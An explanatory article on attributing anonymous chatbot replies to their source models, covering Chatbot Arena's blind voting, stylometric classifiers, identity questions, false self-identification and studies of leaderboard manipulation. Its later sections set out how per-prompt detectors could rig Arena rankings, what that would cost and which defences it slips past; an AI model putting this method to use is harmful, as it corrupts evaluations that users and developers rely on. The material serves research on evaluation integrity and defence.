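# Identifying which language model wrote an anonymous response

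## Blind comparisons and how identification is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are well-known examples. Many prompts have no single right answer, so researchers and companies often compare models by having a rater read two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. This is a blind pairwise comparison if the rater does not know which models wrote the replies. The rater is often a person, though language models now do a good deal of the judging too.

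Hiding the models' names makes a comparison blind only if the rater can't work them out from the text. Researchers use the term "attribution" for identifying the model, model family or company that produced a text. People, trained classifiers (programs that sort texts into categories) and other language models have all tried it, with very uneven success.

### One vote in Chatbot Arena

The best-known blind comparison is Chatbot Arena, a free public website that began collecting votes in April 2023 under the research organisation LMSYS. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes how a vote worked in 2023 and 2024. A visitor typed a prompt, and the site drew two models and showed their replies side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor could continue the conversation with both before pressing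 one of four buttons, to choose A, choose B, call it a tie or reject both replies. The site revealed the models' names only after the vote.

According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the current site keeps the same order and draws new models after every vote. So a voter who has just learnt that the left-hand model was Claude can't simply apply that knowledge to the next prompt.

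The vote then feeds the ranking. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, the founding paper of the site, used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical tool for paired contests. It gives each language model one number for its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Two models of equal strength each have a predicted 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 1 gives the stronger model about 73%. The software fits the strengths to all the votes together, so beating a strong model raises a score more than beating a weak one. It also reweights the votes because the site shows some pairs more often than others. A new public model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear in the ranking.

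According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count only if the visitor cast them while the models were anonymous. Chiang and colleagues also used a keyword filter to remove conversations that contained a model's or company's name. In July 2025 the site strengthened its screening with a language model that looks for prompts such as "What is your name?". Under 4% of votes involve such prompts, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

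### Why names are hidden, and what stays visible

The site hides model names because, as Chen and colleagues point out, voters who don't know which model they are judging can't be swayed by its reputation. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) found that raters couldn't tell human text from machine-written text, yet preferred text labeled "Human Generated", even when the label was false. Those labels distinguished people from machines rather than one company from another, but it would be surprising if a famous brand had no effect.

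Blind comparisons hide the models' names but not their writing style, and voters respond to style in ways that have little to do with whether an answer is right. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang corrected the ranking for length, headings, bold type and lists, and several models changed places. This doesn't show that voters recognised the models, since a person can like long answers with headings without knowing which model wrote them. But the features that sway votes can also identify a model.

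*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a test of medical answers, found that language models acting as judges favoured their own answers even when the models' names were hidden. Showing the names slightly weakened this preference.

Arena has seen a similar effect among human voters. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of its one-to-one chats into blind battles, in which two anonymous models take over a conversation that another model began. Models from the same company as the earlier replies had an advantage, and in May 2026 Arena began to correct the ranking for it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* gives no cause, but the advantage could arise without voters knowing the models' names. Voters may have preferred a style they had got used to over the last few replies, or a model may continue text from its own company more smoothly.

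Some researchers try to hide more than the model's name. The procedure in *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also removes model-specific formatting and stylistic markers "where possible". That qualification matters because headings and bold type are easy to remove, but nobody can remove a model's choice of words without rewriting the answer the rater is supposed to judge.

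### What identifies a model, and how precisely

A self-identification leak is text in a reply that appears to reveal which model wrote it, such as "I am Claude" or a mention of Anthropic. These leaks are easy to filter, and they are not always accurate, since models sometimes claim to be other models.

Other clues are habits that an attentive reader can notice without special tools, such as a stock opening phrase, frequent bullet points, or a chatty tone. Someone who uses several chatbots every day will pick these up, but may be wrong about them.

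Some statistical regularities can be found only by a program. Nobody reading a single reply can see that its author uses some ordinary word slightly more often than a rival does. Researchers call the measurement of such habits stylometry, and a pattern that sets one model apart from the others is its fingerprint. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) shuffled the words of each reply into random order. A classifier could still name the source almost as well as before, so knowing which words occurred, and how often, was nearly enough. A classifier's success with these patterns is therefore poor evidence that a human voter could do the same.

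An answer can also be right about the lab or model family but wrong about the exact model. If gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 wrote the response, a guess of "GPT-4o" gets the lab (OpenAI) and the family (GPT) right but the model wrong. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that models asked to identify themselves generally gave only a family name, such as "Llama", without the version or size. The researchers counted a reply as a match if it contained the model's name or its company's name.

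How precisely a voter must identify a model depends on the voter's goal. Someone who dislikes Meta only needs to identify the lab to vote against its models out of spite, but someone who wants to push one particular model up the ranking needs to identify the exact version, because the ranking lists versions.

### Chance level, candidate lists and test data

An accuracy figure means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy of random guessing. The chance level is 50% with two equally likely candidates and 20% with five. Sun and colleagues report that a classifier picked the right chatbot out of five 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In small trials, a score above the chance level can easily be luck. A person who flips a coin between two candidates will get six or more right out of ten about 38% of the time, so 60% on ten replies is little evidence of skill. Scoring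 60% on a thousand replies by luck would be very unlikely.

These examples are all closed-set attribution, where the true source is always on a list of candidates. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) defines open-set attribution for human authors as a task where the writer may be missing from the list and the method has to detect this. The hardest version for chatbots has no list, so the reader must name the model from the text alone.

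Anyone can look up Arena's public models, but the site also tests unreleased ones under codenames, so a voter working from the public list could be judging a model that isn't on it. Arena's policy in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* guarantees only that at least 20% of battles will involve public models alone.

Open-set attribution has no obvious chance level. A random pick from hundreds of models would almost never be right, so beating it shows little. A fair baseline is the score of the best strategy that ignores the texts. For example, if 40% of the texts in a test came from OpenAI, a person who always answered "OpenAI" would name the right lab 40% of the time.

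Researchers also have to test a classifier on replies it wasn't trained on, because a flexible classifier can memorise its training examples. Sun and colleagues collected 11,000 texts from each model, trained on 10,000 and held out the other 1,000.

How far a detector's results generalise depends on what the study held out. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* trained a separate detector for each prompt on 80% of the replies and tested it on the other 20%, so the test replies answered the same prompt as the training replies. That set-up is reasonable for studying an attacker, who can choose the prompt, but it doesn't show how the same detector would do on a conversation whose prompts it wasn't trained on.

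All of this makes accuracies from different tasks hard to compare. Those Arena detectors exceed 95% for most target models, close to the 97.1% for five chatbots, but their chance level is 50%. They only classify whether a reply came from the target model, and half of the test replies did.

Raw accuracy can be misleading when comparing tests with different numbers of candidate models, because chance accuracy differs too. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish between sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of models. Accuracy ranged from 63.1% to 85.5% with two sizes at a time, and was 59.8% with all four. The four-size result is the lowest, but it is about 35 points above chance (25%), while the lowest two-size result is only 13 points above chance (50%).

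Subtracting the chance level doesn't make accuracy figures comparable, because some sets of models are harder to tell apart than others. Five chatbots from five companies were easier to tell apart than any two sizes of Qwen2.5. An accuracy figure should therefore be reported with the number of candidates and their names.

### How a classifier adds up weak cues

Several habits together can be strong evidence of which model wrote a reply, even if no single habit is conclusive. In an invented example, model A writes "certainly" in 30% of its replies and model B in 5%, and a reply is equally likely to have come from either. If the reply contains "certainly", the odds become 6 to 1 for A, or about 86%, because the word is six times as common in A's replies. If the reply also has a heading, which A uses in 60% of replies and B in 20%, the odds triple to 18 to 1, or about 95%.

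The multiplication is correct only if the cues are independent, meaning that within each model's replies, a heading is equally likely with or without "certainly". In practice, cues often occur together. If every reply with "certainly" from either model also had a heading, the heading would add no information and the odds would stay at 6 to 1.

The 95% confidence applies only to this reply. The method's overall accuracy is lower because most replies lack at least one of the two cues, and a missing cue is weaker evidence than a present one. If the cues are independent and each model wrote half the replies, the best possible rule is to answer B only when both cues are missing, which is right 74% of the time. Using "Certainly" alone would be right 62.5% of the time, and using the heading alone, 70%. Each extra cue improves accuracy a bit, so real classifiers use a great many.

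The starting odds matter just as much. If A had written only one reply in a hundred, and the other ninety-nine came from models with B's habits, the same two cues would move the odds that A wrote a given reply from 1:99 to 18:99, a probability of about 15%. A detector that does well on a test where half the replies come from its target can therefore still raise mostly false alarms when the target is rare.

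Logistic regression is the standard way to learn such weights from examples. It adds logarithms where the example above multiplied. The 1.79 for "certainly" plus 1.10 for the heading makes 2.89, the logarithm of 18. Nobody has to supply the percentages, because the program takes replies labeled with their true source and adjusts its weights until its predicted probabilities fit those labels as closely as possible. Since it fits all the weights together, two cues that always occur together split the weight instead of being counted twice.

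The Bradley–Terry ranking is a logistic regression whose weights are the models' strengths. This allowed Li and colleagues to correct for style by adding length and formatting to the regression as extra terms with their own weights.

A classifier needs text converted to numbers. The simplest method is a bag-of-words, which counts how often each word occurs and ignores the order, so "Sure, here is a list" and "Here is a list, sure" get the same counts. TF-IDF uses these counts but gives more weight to words that are rare across the collection. In its basic form, it multiplies each count by log(N/n), where N is the number of texts and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 replies, a word that occurs in all of them gets a weight of zero, while a word that occurs in 100 gets log 10, about 2.3, each time it appears.

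An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a whole text. It can reflect word order and meaning as well as vocabulary. Sun and colleagues took an existing embedding model, LLM2vec, and trained it further on replies from known sources, with a final layer that gives each candidate one score. This beat the four older embedding models they tried. However, the individual numbers in an embedding have no plain meaning, unlike the weight of a word such as "certainly" in a bag-of-words model, so researchers need further experiments to find out which features of a reply identified its source.

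## Asking an anonymous model its name

The easiest way to identify an anonymous chatbot is to ask it what model it is. The voter doesn't need training data or the ability to recognize a model's writing style, and most of the chatbots researchers tested in 2024 answered directly.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* measured how often this works. The researchers put five questions about identity to each model, 1,000 times per question. These are the success rates for seven of the models, in percent, with any mention of the model's or company's name counted as a success:

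| Question | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o mini | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Mixtral 8x7B | Qwen2 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Who are you?" | 99.3 | 97.2 | 92.7 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 97.3 | 91.8 |
| "Which model are you?" | 100.0 | 96.5 | 92.9 | 98.4 | 66.4 | 31.8 | 98.2 |
| "What is your model name?" | 98.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 92.7 | 45.5 | 97.6 |
| "How should I refer to you as an AI?" | 100.0 | 0.0 | 12.7 | 97.9 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 24.5 |
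| "How would you define your role or identity as an AI?" | 100.0 | 99.1 | 0.0 | 95.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 7.3 |

"Who are you?" was the only question that got every model to give its name more than 90% of the time. Results for the other questions depended heavily on the model. For example, "How should I refer to you as an AI?" always got the name from Claude 3.5 Sonnet but never from Gemini 1.5 Pro. A model can reasonably answer that question with "You can call me Assistant", which contains no model name to match.

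The results for Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, are harder to explain. It gave its name in 97.3% of replies to "Who are you?" but in only 31.8% of replies to "Which model are you?", though the two questions mean much the same to a person. Perhaps Mistral trained it on the first wording and not the second, but that's a guess.

All seven models date from 2024 or earlier. Krishna and Jain (2026) tested 16 models, most of them newer, in *STEMMA*. They expected models to do adequately on direct questions and used harder ones, so their figures can't be used to update the table.

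### Why the answer is a brand and not a version

A language model can't look up its own file name, which helps explain why it usually names only its model family. It answers a question about itself as it would any other, using patterns learned in training and the text it is given. That text often includes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator puts before the conversation and the user normally doesn't see.

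System prompts tend to give the brand. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked GPT-4o for its system prompt on the ChatGPT website, and it produced one that began "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI." A model that repeats this line will name the product and the company but not the version.

Training can have the same effect. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese company iFlytek. Spark answered every question about its identity with the same stock reply, that it was iFlytek Spark, developed by iFlytek. That reply does not distinguish between the three versions in the study (Lite, Pro and Max).

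When a model does state its version, it may give an older one. Li and colleagues cite reports of GPT-4 calling itself GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. This mistake would be expected if the model learned its name from training text, because text written before a model's release can discuss its predecessors but rarely the model itself.

A company name can fit more than one candidate. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemma 2 both come from Google, so "I was made by Google" counted as a success for either one.

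### Pseudonyms in a government test

Replacing a model's name with a pseudonym doesn't stop the model from giving its real one. In October 2024, Humane Intelligence ran an exercise for ARIA, an evaluation programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The organisers gave the chatbots pseudonyms, and participants tried to make the chatbots break their own rules.

In the blog post *ARIA AI "Red Team" Challenge*, one participant recalls starting each scenario by asking the model for its name and developer. Two of the three models answered immediately, and the third answered after a second prompt. The participant lists them as Gemini, Claude and an OpenAI model "based on" ChatGPT, without versions.

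This is one person's report about three models, not a pairwise comparison, and the names apparently came from the models themselves. The post still ends with a verdict on the three companies, in which Anthropic comes out best and Gemini is the biggest disappointment. The participant may well have reached the same verdict without the names, but nobody can check that because the participant asked for them first.

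### Which votes Arena discards

Arena leaves votes out of its ranking if the visitor tried to find out which model was answering. The keyword filter it used in 2024 was simple, but it could throw out innocent conversations. For example, a list that included "Claude" would also match a question about Claude Monet.

The language-model filter that LMArena added in July 2025 checks the user's intent instead. According to the latest description in the site's changelog, if a user directly tries to extract details about the model, the site drops the conversation and any "associated conversations", a term it doesn't define. In January 2026 LMArena rebuilt its data processing and began to apply the filter more consistently across all votes. The rebuild included other changes, and together they barely moved the rankings.

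The changelog gives the share of votes removed, under 4%, but not the number. The site may remove somewhat more than that, since it also discards the associated conversations. For comparison, a separate filter against repeated prompts removes about 10% of votes.

Discarding these votes protects the ranking, but the comparison is still no longer blind for the visitor, who has read the name. Regular visitors may also learn to recognise a model's style from the votes that do count, because the site reveals both names after each vote.

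Filtering model names out of replies doesn't change their other wording or formatting, so a detector trained on word counts can still work on replies that contain no name.

Arena gives each unreleased model a codename, but the codename doesn't affect what the model writes, so a visitor could still learn from its responses which company built it.

The 2025 filter doesn't depend on whether the model's answer was true, which is sensible because a voter who wrongly believes that a reply came from ChatGPT may still be swayed by ChatGPT's reputation. But the truth of the answer matters a great deal to someone trying to identify the real source.

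### How often the name is false

The success rates in the table measure how often, for example, an OpenAI model names OpenAI. To judge how far to trust that answer, a voter needs the chance that a model that names OpenAI comes from OpenAI, which can be very different.

In an invented example, a site draws from ten equally likely models. One is OpenAI's, and when asked it names the company 95% of the time. Two of the others falsely name OpenAI 20% of the time, and the remaining seven never do. A reply that names OpenAI then comes from OpenAI with probability

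0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20 + 0.20) ≈ 0.70

Even a question about its name that the OpenAI model nearly always answers correctly would mislead the voter in three out of ten cases where a model gave the name "OpenAI".

Researchers say a model shows "identity confusion" when it falsely claims to be another model or to come from another developer. Li and colleagues asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions and found identity confusion in seven of them (26%). They also counted some wrong descriptions of a model's own background as identity confusion.

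That figure is a share of models, not of replies. The study stopped questioning a model after its first confused answer, so a model that gave one such answer counted the same as one that always gave a false name. A language model sorted the answers. The study lists two of the seven models as proprietary in its text but three in the accompanying table, so that breakdown is uncertain.

The most common error was naming the wrong creator, in 63% of the cases. Models almost never gave a false name for themselves. Li and colleagues suspect that developers had already fixed such errors after bad publicity. Spark fits that explanation, because it had appeared to say in an earlier exchange that OpenAI developed it but made no such mistake in the test.

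A model may also lose votes by giving a false name. In a survey by the same researchers, 208 people said which tasks they would still use a chatbot for after it made various errors. The number of tasks fell by 36% when the chatbot gave itself the wrong name, compared with 14% when it got a simple number comparison wrong. These are stated intentions, and people may be more forgiving when they are looking at a good answer.

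Krishna and Jain found much higher rates of false identity claims in some newer models, using prompts they designed to draw them out. They held 120 conversations with each model, or 90 if it could read only text. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether the model had falsely claimed an identity. The strict rate counts only direct first-person claims, and the lenient rate adds hedged guesses and claims made in role-play.

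MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest strict rate, 82%, and a lenient rate of 96%. The strict and lenient rates were 74% and 92% for Qwen3.5-Plus, and 66% and 81% for Step-3.5-Flash. GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B had rates near zero. Models that named the wrong company usually named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

A voter who plainly asks "Who are you?" will probably get false answers less often than these rates, because the prompts were adversarial and a conversation with both a true and a false direct claim counted as false. Krishna and Jain checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand and found that it was inconsistent about which false claims were direct and which were indirect. Such mistakes affect the strict rate but not the lenient one. The lenient rate, however, includes false names given in role-play, which are hardly claims.

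The results show that models differ greatly, even within a family. Kimi's strict rate fell from 61% in K2.5 to 11% in K2.6, and Qwen's fell from 74% in 3.5-Plus to 14% in 3.6-Plus. A voter therefore can't assume that a new version will be as reliable or unreliable about its name as earlier models in its family.

### Where false names come from

Training text is the most obvious source of wrong answers, because much of what people write about chatbots concerns a few famous ones. Li and colleagues argue that a model cannot correctly identify itself unless its developer trains it to. iFlytek similarly said that its Spark model appeared to be linked to OpenAI because the training data had included links to OpenAI's developer pages. The company was defending itself against a charge of rebranding ChatGPT, so its explanation alone isn't strong evidence.

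Two other cases fit the explanation. Gemini Pro reportedly gave its name as Wenxin, Baidu's chatbot, when users asked in Chinese, which makes sense if Chinese text about chatbots often mentions Baidu. GPT-4 tends to give the names of its predecessors.

Li and colleagues also found no identity confusion in the four models they classed as fine-tuned, meaning existing models that had been trained further for a particular use. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning helps, but all four were variants of Llama 2. Seven of the other 23 models were confused, and if the four had the same 30% risk, there would still be about a 23% chance that none of them was confused. Spark's improvement is better evidence that a developer can correct the problem.

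Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, is the more contentious explanation. If some of those outputs contain "I am Claude", the new model may learn to say it, and it may also pick up the other model's style. Krishna and Jain argue that their results suggest distillation because so many models answered with the name Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

But ordinary training text would produce the same pattern. Those three companies make some of the best-known chatbots, so a model that repeated common names would often name them. Krishna and Jain accept that their evidence is only correlational. The steep falls between versions don't show where the false names came from either. Krishna and Jain suggest that the developers may have trained the later models to give the right name, which would hide the false names whatever their source.

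These two causes are also hard to separate. People post chatbot replies online, and those replies can end up in other models' training text. A model can then learn another model's name even if its developer never intended to distil anything.

Li and colleagues tested a stronger suspicion, that a confused model is really another company's model under a new label. They gave models the same questions and measured how often each used different parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. If p and q are the lists of frequencies for two models, the distance between them is

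d(p, q) = √[(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + … + (pₙ − qₙ)²]

Versions of the same model should be close together, and the distance between two sizes of GPT-2 was 0.9, which is close. The confused models differed clearly from the models they claimed to be. Li and colleagues conclude that the false names were hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model produces without copying them from a particular source.

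This is decent evidence against simple relabeling, but it doesn't rule out distillation. A model trained on a few thousand of ChatGPT's answers, among much other text, could give ChatGPT's name and still use nouns and verbs in its own proportions. The measure also wasn't very stable, since some models from different companies, such as DeepSeek and Yi-34B, looked alike on one set of questions and different on another.

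The evidence for system prompts is much stronger, because Lehr and colleagues could change them and see the effect. In their word-sorting task, the model received a list of words, some referring to oneself ("I", "me", "mine") and some to others ("they", "them", "theirs"), and wrote one of two model names after each. A single line in the system prompt told the model either its true identity or that it was the other model. Each condition had 240 queries.

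The table shows the percentage of words that the models sorted as if their true name meant "me" and the rival's name meant someone else. Random sorting would give 50%.

| Model | Rival | Told its true identity | Told that it was the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Gemini | 98.1 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | Claude | 98.9 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT | 81.0 | 44.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude | 76.9 | 4.3 |

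One false sentence about its identity made GPT-4o switch almost completely to the assigned name. Gemini 2.0 Flash switched just as readily when told that it was Claude, but its answers split almost evenly when it was told that it was GPT. The same sentence also changed which model's name both models paired with positive words, an effect related to the way some model judges favour their own answers. This preference followed the assigned name even when it belonged to an invented model called Kingo.

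The models may only have been role-playing. Lehr and colleagues tried to rule this out for the positive words by adding an instruction to be neutral, and Gemini's preference didn't change. The distinction hardly matters to a voter, because a model that plays Claude convincingly gives the same wrong answer as one that is confused about its identity.

Some models accept a false identity when the question implies one. When Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which version of Claude they were, both said Claude 2.0. The researchers used an API, which lets programs query a model without the public website's system prompt. Because the question was leading, the result shows how easily these models go along with a suggestion, but it is little evidence of what they would have answered without one.

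That helps explain why this result differs from the high success rates for "Who are you?", a question that doesn't suggest a name. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, gave its own or OpenAI's name in 92.7% of replies to that question. A voter who asks "Are you Claude?" may get a yes from a model that would have named OpenAI if asked "Who are you?"

The answer can also depend on the operator's system prompt. A company can include the model's correct name in the system prompt on its own website, while another site using the same model may include a different name or none. On Arena, the provider of a public model may choose the system prompt, so the model may answer differently there than on its developer's website.

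## Picking out one model's replies in Chatbot Arena

A voter can look for a particular model without asking any model its name. If someone has collected that model's earlier answers to a prompt, a small program can compare a new answer with them and estimate whether the same model wrote it.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, the source of the success rates for identity questions, also tested such a program on Arena's models. In it, Yangsibo Huang, Milad Nasr and colleagues asked whether someone could identify a chosen model's replies often enough to move it up or down the ranking, so each of their detectors identifies a single target model.

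### One detector for each prompt

Huang and colleagues chose 22 models from the Arena leaderboard, made by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. They used 200 prompts of each of eight types and collected 50 replies from each model to every prompt. Five types were ordinary chat in English, Chinese, Spanish, Indonesian and Persian, taken from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The other three were coding tasks, mathematics problems and requests for harmful help, such as a plan for hacking a government database.

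They then trained a separate logistic regression for each combination of target model and prompt. Each dataset had 100 replies, 50 from the target and 50 picked at random from the other models. They used 80 for training and 20 for testing.

One hundred replies is very little data for a text classifier, but it can be enough because they all answer the same question, so most of the differences between them come from the models. If the question is how to guard against identity theft, one model may nearly always mention freezing your credit, and another may nearly always end with a disclaimer. However, each detector works for only one prompt.

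With 20 test replies, a single detector's score can only move in steps of 5 percentage points. The published figures are steadier, because they are averages over 200 prompts and so cover 4,000 test replies for each target and prompt type. These are the averages on English prompts for seven of the models, in percent, where random guessing would score 50%:

| Target model | Bag-of-words | TF-IDF | Length in words |
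|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.7 | 92.6 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94.7 | 93.5 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.8 | 92.3 | 68.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.8 | 91.2 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.7 | 94.4 | 77.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 95.7 | 93.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2 72B | 92.0 | 88.4 | 70.2 |

The length of a reply is a useful but weak clue. Counting how often each word appears worked far better, and it beat TF-IDF for every model. Huang and colleagues don't explain why TF-IDF did worse. One possible reason is that it gives less weight to very common words, and how often a model uses words like "you" or "the" may help identify it.

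### Why the choice of prompt matters

Accuracy was higher on mathematics, coding, harmful requests and non-English prompts than on ordinary English chat. Huang and colleagues attribute this to models answering such prompts very differently from one another, but they didn't test the explanation.

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), a study of how to identify the model behind a chatbot with a few well-chosen questions, gives two conditions for a good prompt. Different models should answer it differently, and the same model should answer it in much the same way every time.

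A mathematics problem may well meet both conditions. One of the prompts asks for the centre of a circle, given its equation. Every competent model should get the same answer, but models can set out the steps and write the symbols differently, and each model probably does this the same way on most attempts. Models can also have habits in code, such as how they name variables and how many comments they write.

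Models often answer harmful requests with stock refusals. Pasquini and colleagues found that the phrasing of a refusal can be specific to one version of a model and changes little with the system prompt. For the other languages, a plausible reason is that developers trained their models on different amounts of text in each one, but nobody in these studies checked this.

The main claim of more than 95% accuracy depends on this choice of prompt. With ordinary English prompts, only three of the seven models in the table were identified with more than 95% accuracy. Huang and colleagues say that the best accuracy across their prompts is around 95% for most models, and they argue that a manipulator can test prompts in advance and keep the ones that work.

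Choosing individual prompts by their test scores would be risky, though. A detector that is right 95% of the time gets all 20 test replies right in about 36% of tests, so out of 200 equally good prompts, about 72 would look perfect. Anyone who chose one of them would need to test it on fresh replies to find out how good it was.

### What a balanced test hides

Half of the replies in each test came from the target model, but on Arena the share is far smaller.

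The following numbers are an illustration, not a result from the study. Suppose that the target writes 1 in 100 replies, and that a detector flags 95% of the target's replies and 5% of everyone else's. Out of 10,000 replies, 100 come from the target and 9,900 don't:

- The detector flags 95 of the target's 100 replies.
- It also flags 495 of the other 9,900.

Only 95 of the 590 flags (16%) are right. The detector is still 95% accurate overall, because it also leaves 9,405 replies from other models unflagged. But a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate, so accuracy is a poor measure here.

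The real share on Arena may be even lower. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, estimated that a given model had about a 1% chance of taking part in a new battle, assuming that each of the over 190 models on the site was equally likely to appear. Since each battle has two replies, the target would write only about 1 in 190 replies, and only 9% of the flags would be right. A newly released model can appear much more often, because the site needs votes on it.

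If the target model writes 1 in 100 replies, at least half of a detector's flags will be right only if it wrongly flags no more than about 1% of the other replies. Twenty test replies, about ten of them from other models, are far too few to tell whether a detector is that accurate.

Average accuracy can also hide frequent confusion between the target and one other model. A detector that always mistook one of the 21 other models for the target, but made no other errors, would still score 97.6%, because that model supplies about 5% of the negative examples and 2.4% of the whole test. On a site that showed all 22 models equally often, half of the detector's flags would be wrong.

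### What this could do to the ranking

Huang and colleagues simulated the effect on the ranking offline, using about 1.7 million past votes and assuming 95% detection accuracy. Moving a model one place among the top five took between 163 and 3,125 votes, depending on the model and the direction. They write that moving one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but two of the eight such moves in their table took more. The lowest-ranked model needed 126 votes to rise one place.

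The simulated manipulator needed far more battles than votes, from 10,000 to 196,000 battles for one place in the top five, because the target seldom came up and the manipulator voted only when the detector flagged it. In most of these results, it voted in about 1.5% of battles, which is roughly how often one of 129 equally likely models would appear. With a 5% false alarm rate, it should have voted in about one battle in ten. So the simulation doesn't seem to count votes cast on false alarms, and its totals may be too low.

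In the January 2025 paper, Arena said it was not aware of any attempts to manipulate its leaderboard this way. This is some evidence that there were none, since some of its staff co-wrote the paper and had access to the voting records. But it doesn't rule out a manipulator whose votes looked normal.

### Defences and their limits

According to Huang and colleagues, if Arena had no defences, a manipulator's main expense would be collecting replies to train the detectors, which would cost at most $440 for 200 prompts. But Arena already had bot protection, limits on how much one person could vote and some detection of malicious users. At the time of the paper, it was also adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test that tries to tell people from bots.

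Requiring logins makes it harder to vote under many identities, because each account needs something like an email address or a phone number. Most honest visitors already have these, but they may ask different questions once they are no longer anonymous, which would change what the ranking measures.

Limits on votes per account force a manipulator to spread votes over many accounts. The simulation used records from about 477,000 users, who cast an average of 3.5 votes each, so a strict limit would affect few people, though it would restrict the most active. Huang and colleagues suggest the median user's activity as one possible limit, which would restrict everyone above it.

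Anomaly detection looks for users with unusual voting patterns. The paper's version calculates how likely a user's votes would be if an ordinary visitor had cast them, and compares the result with the same calculation for simulated ordinary visitors. It flags the user if fewer than 1% of the simulated visitors look at least as unusual. This caught a simulated manipulator who voted at random whenever the target model was absent, but it failed against one whose other votes followed the public ranking.

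The researchers proposed publishing slightly inaccurate scores, so that anyone who copied them would stand out. Making the scores less accurate catches more manipulators but makes the ranking less useful to everyone else. The test also has its own base-rate problem, since by design it flags about 1% of honest users. Among 477,000 people, that would be nearly 4,800, probably many more than the number of manipulators.

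Min and colleagues tried a filter that throws out votes for a model whose existing score is far below its opponent's. It reduced the effect of manipulation but didn't eliminate it. The filter must also throw out some honest votes, because people sometimes prefer the weaker model's answer.

Rejecting repeated prompts, or giving them less weight, is a more specific defence against these detectors. If each detector works for only one prompt, a manipulator would have to collect new replies for every battle, which would cost about $2.20 per battle, or $22,000 for 10,000 battles. Arena does filter repeated prompts, though its changelog doesn't give this defence as the reason.

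This works less well against a classifier that can handle new prompts. Min and colleagues trained one to choose among 25 models, using up to 4,000 prompts. It identified the right model for 79% of replies to prompts outside its training data, compared with 4% by chance. It was also right for 328 of 360 replies that they had collected from three models through Arena. Three models is a small sample, but the result suggests that a classifier trained on replies from elsewhere can still work on the site.

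A company can identify its own model's replies more easily than any outsider can. It knows the training data, may have a record of what the model wrote, and could add a hidden statistical mark, called a watermark, to the model's text.

Huang and colleagues accept that they can't stop a manipulator with enough money to hire many people to vote. Their defences make manipulation more expensive, but they don't hide a model's identity any better from someone who can already recognise it.

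### Questions chosen to reveal the model

Pasquini and colleagues went further in choosing prompts. They were interested in companies that build a chatbot on someone else's model, add a hidden system prompt and don't say which model they used. A security tester may want to identify the model, because some attacks work only on certain models.

Their two conditions can be written with a distance d, which is large when two replies differ a lot. For a question q,

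between(q) = average of d(reply of model v, reply of model w), over pairs of models

within(q) = average of d(reply in setting s, reply in setting t), over pairs of settings for the same model

A setting means the system prompt, the amount of randomness in the output and any other instructions the company adds. A good question has a high "between" and a low "within".

The researchers began with about 50 questions and used a simple search to find a set that worked well together. Some asked about the model's maker or training, some asked for help with something harmful, some were moral questions such as "Is racism wrong?", and some mixed several languages in one sentence. Random strings of letters did poorly alone but could improve a set.

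Asking models to identify themselves was useful even when the answer was false. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, identified itself as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium models correctly answered Phi. A person who believed the answers would misidentify Phi-3-mini, but a classifier can learn that it typically gives this false answer.

LLMmap converts each question and reply into an embedding, and a small neural network combines the results to choose among 42 models. Pasquini and colleagues trained it on replies from every model in 75 settings and tested it with system prompts and other instructions that were not in the training data. With eight questions, it picked the right model 95.3% of the time on average, compared with 2.4% by chance. Accuracy was about 90% after the first three questions and levelled off after eight.

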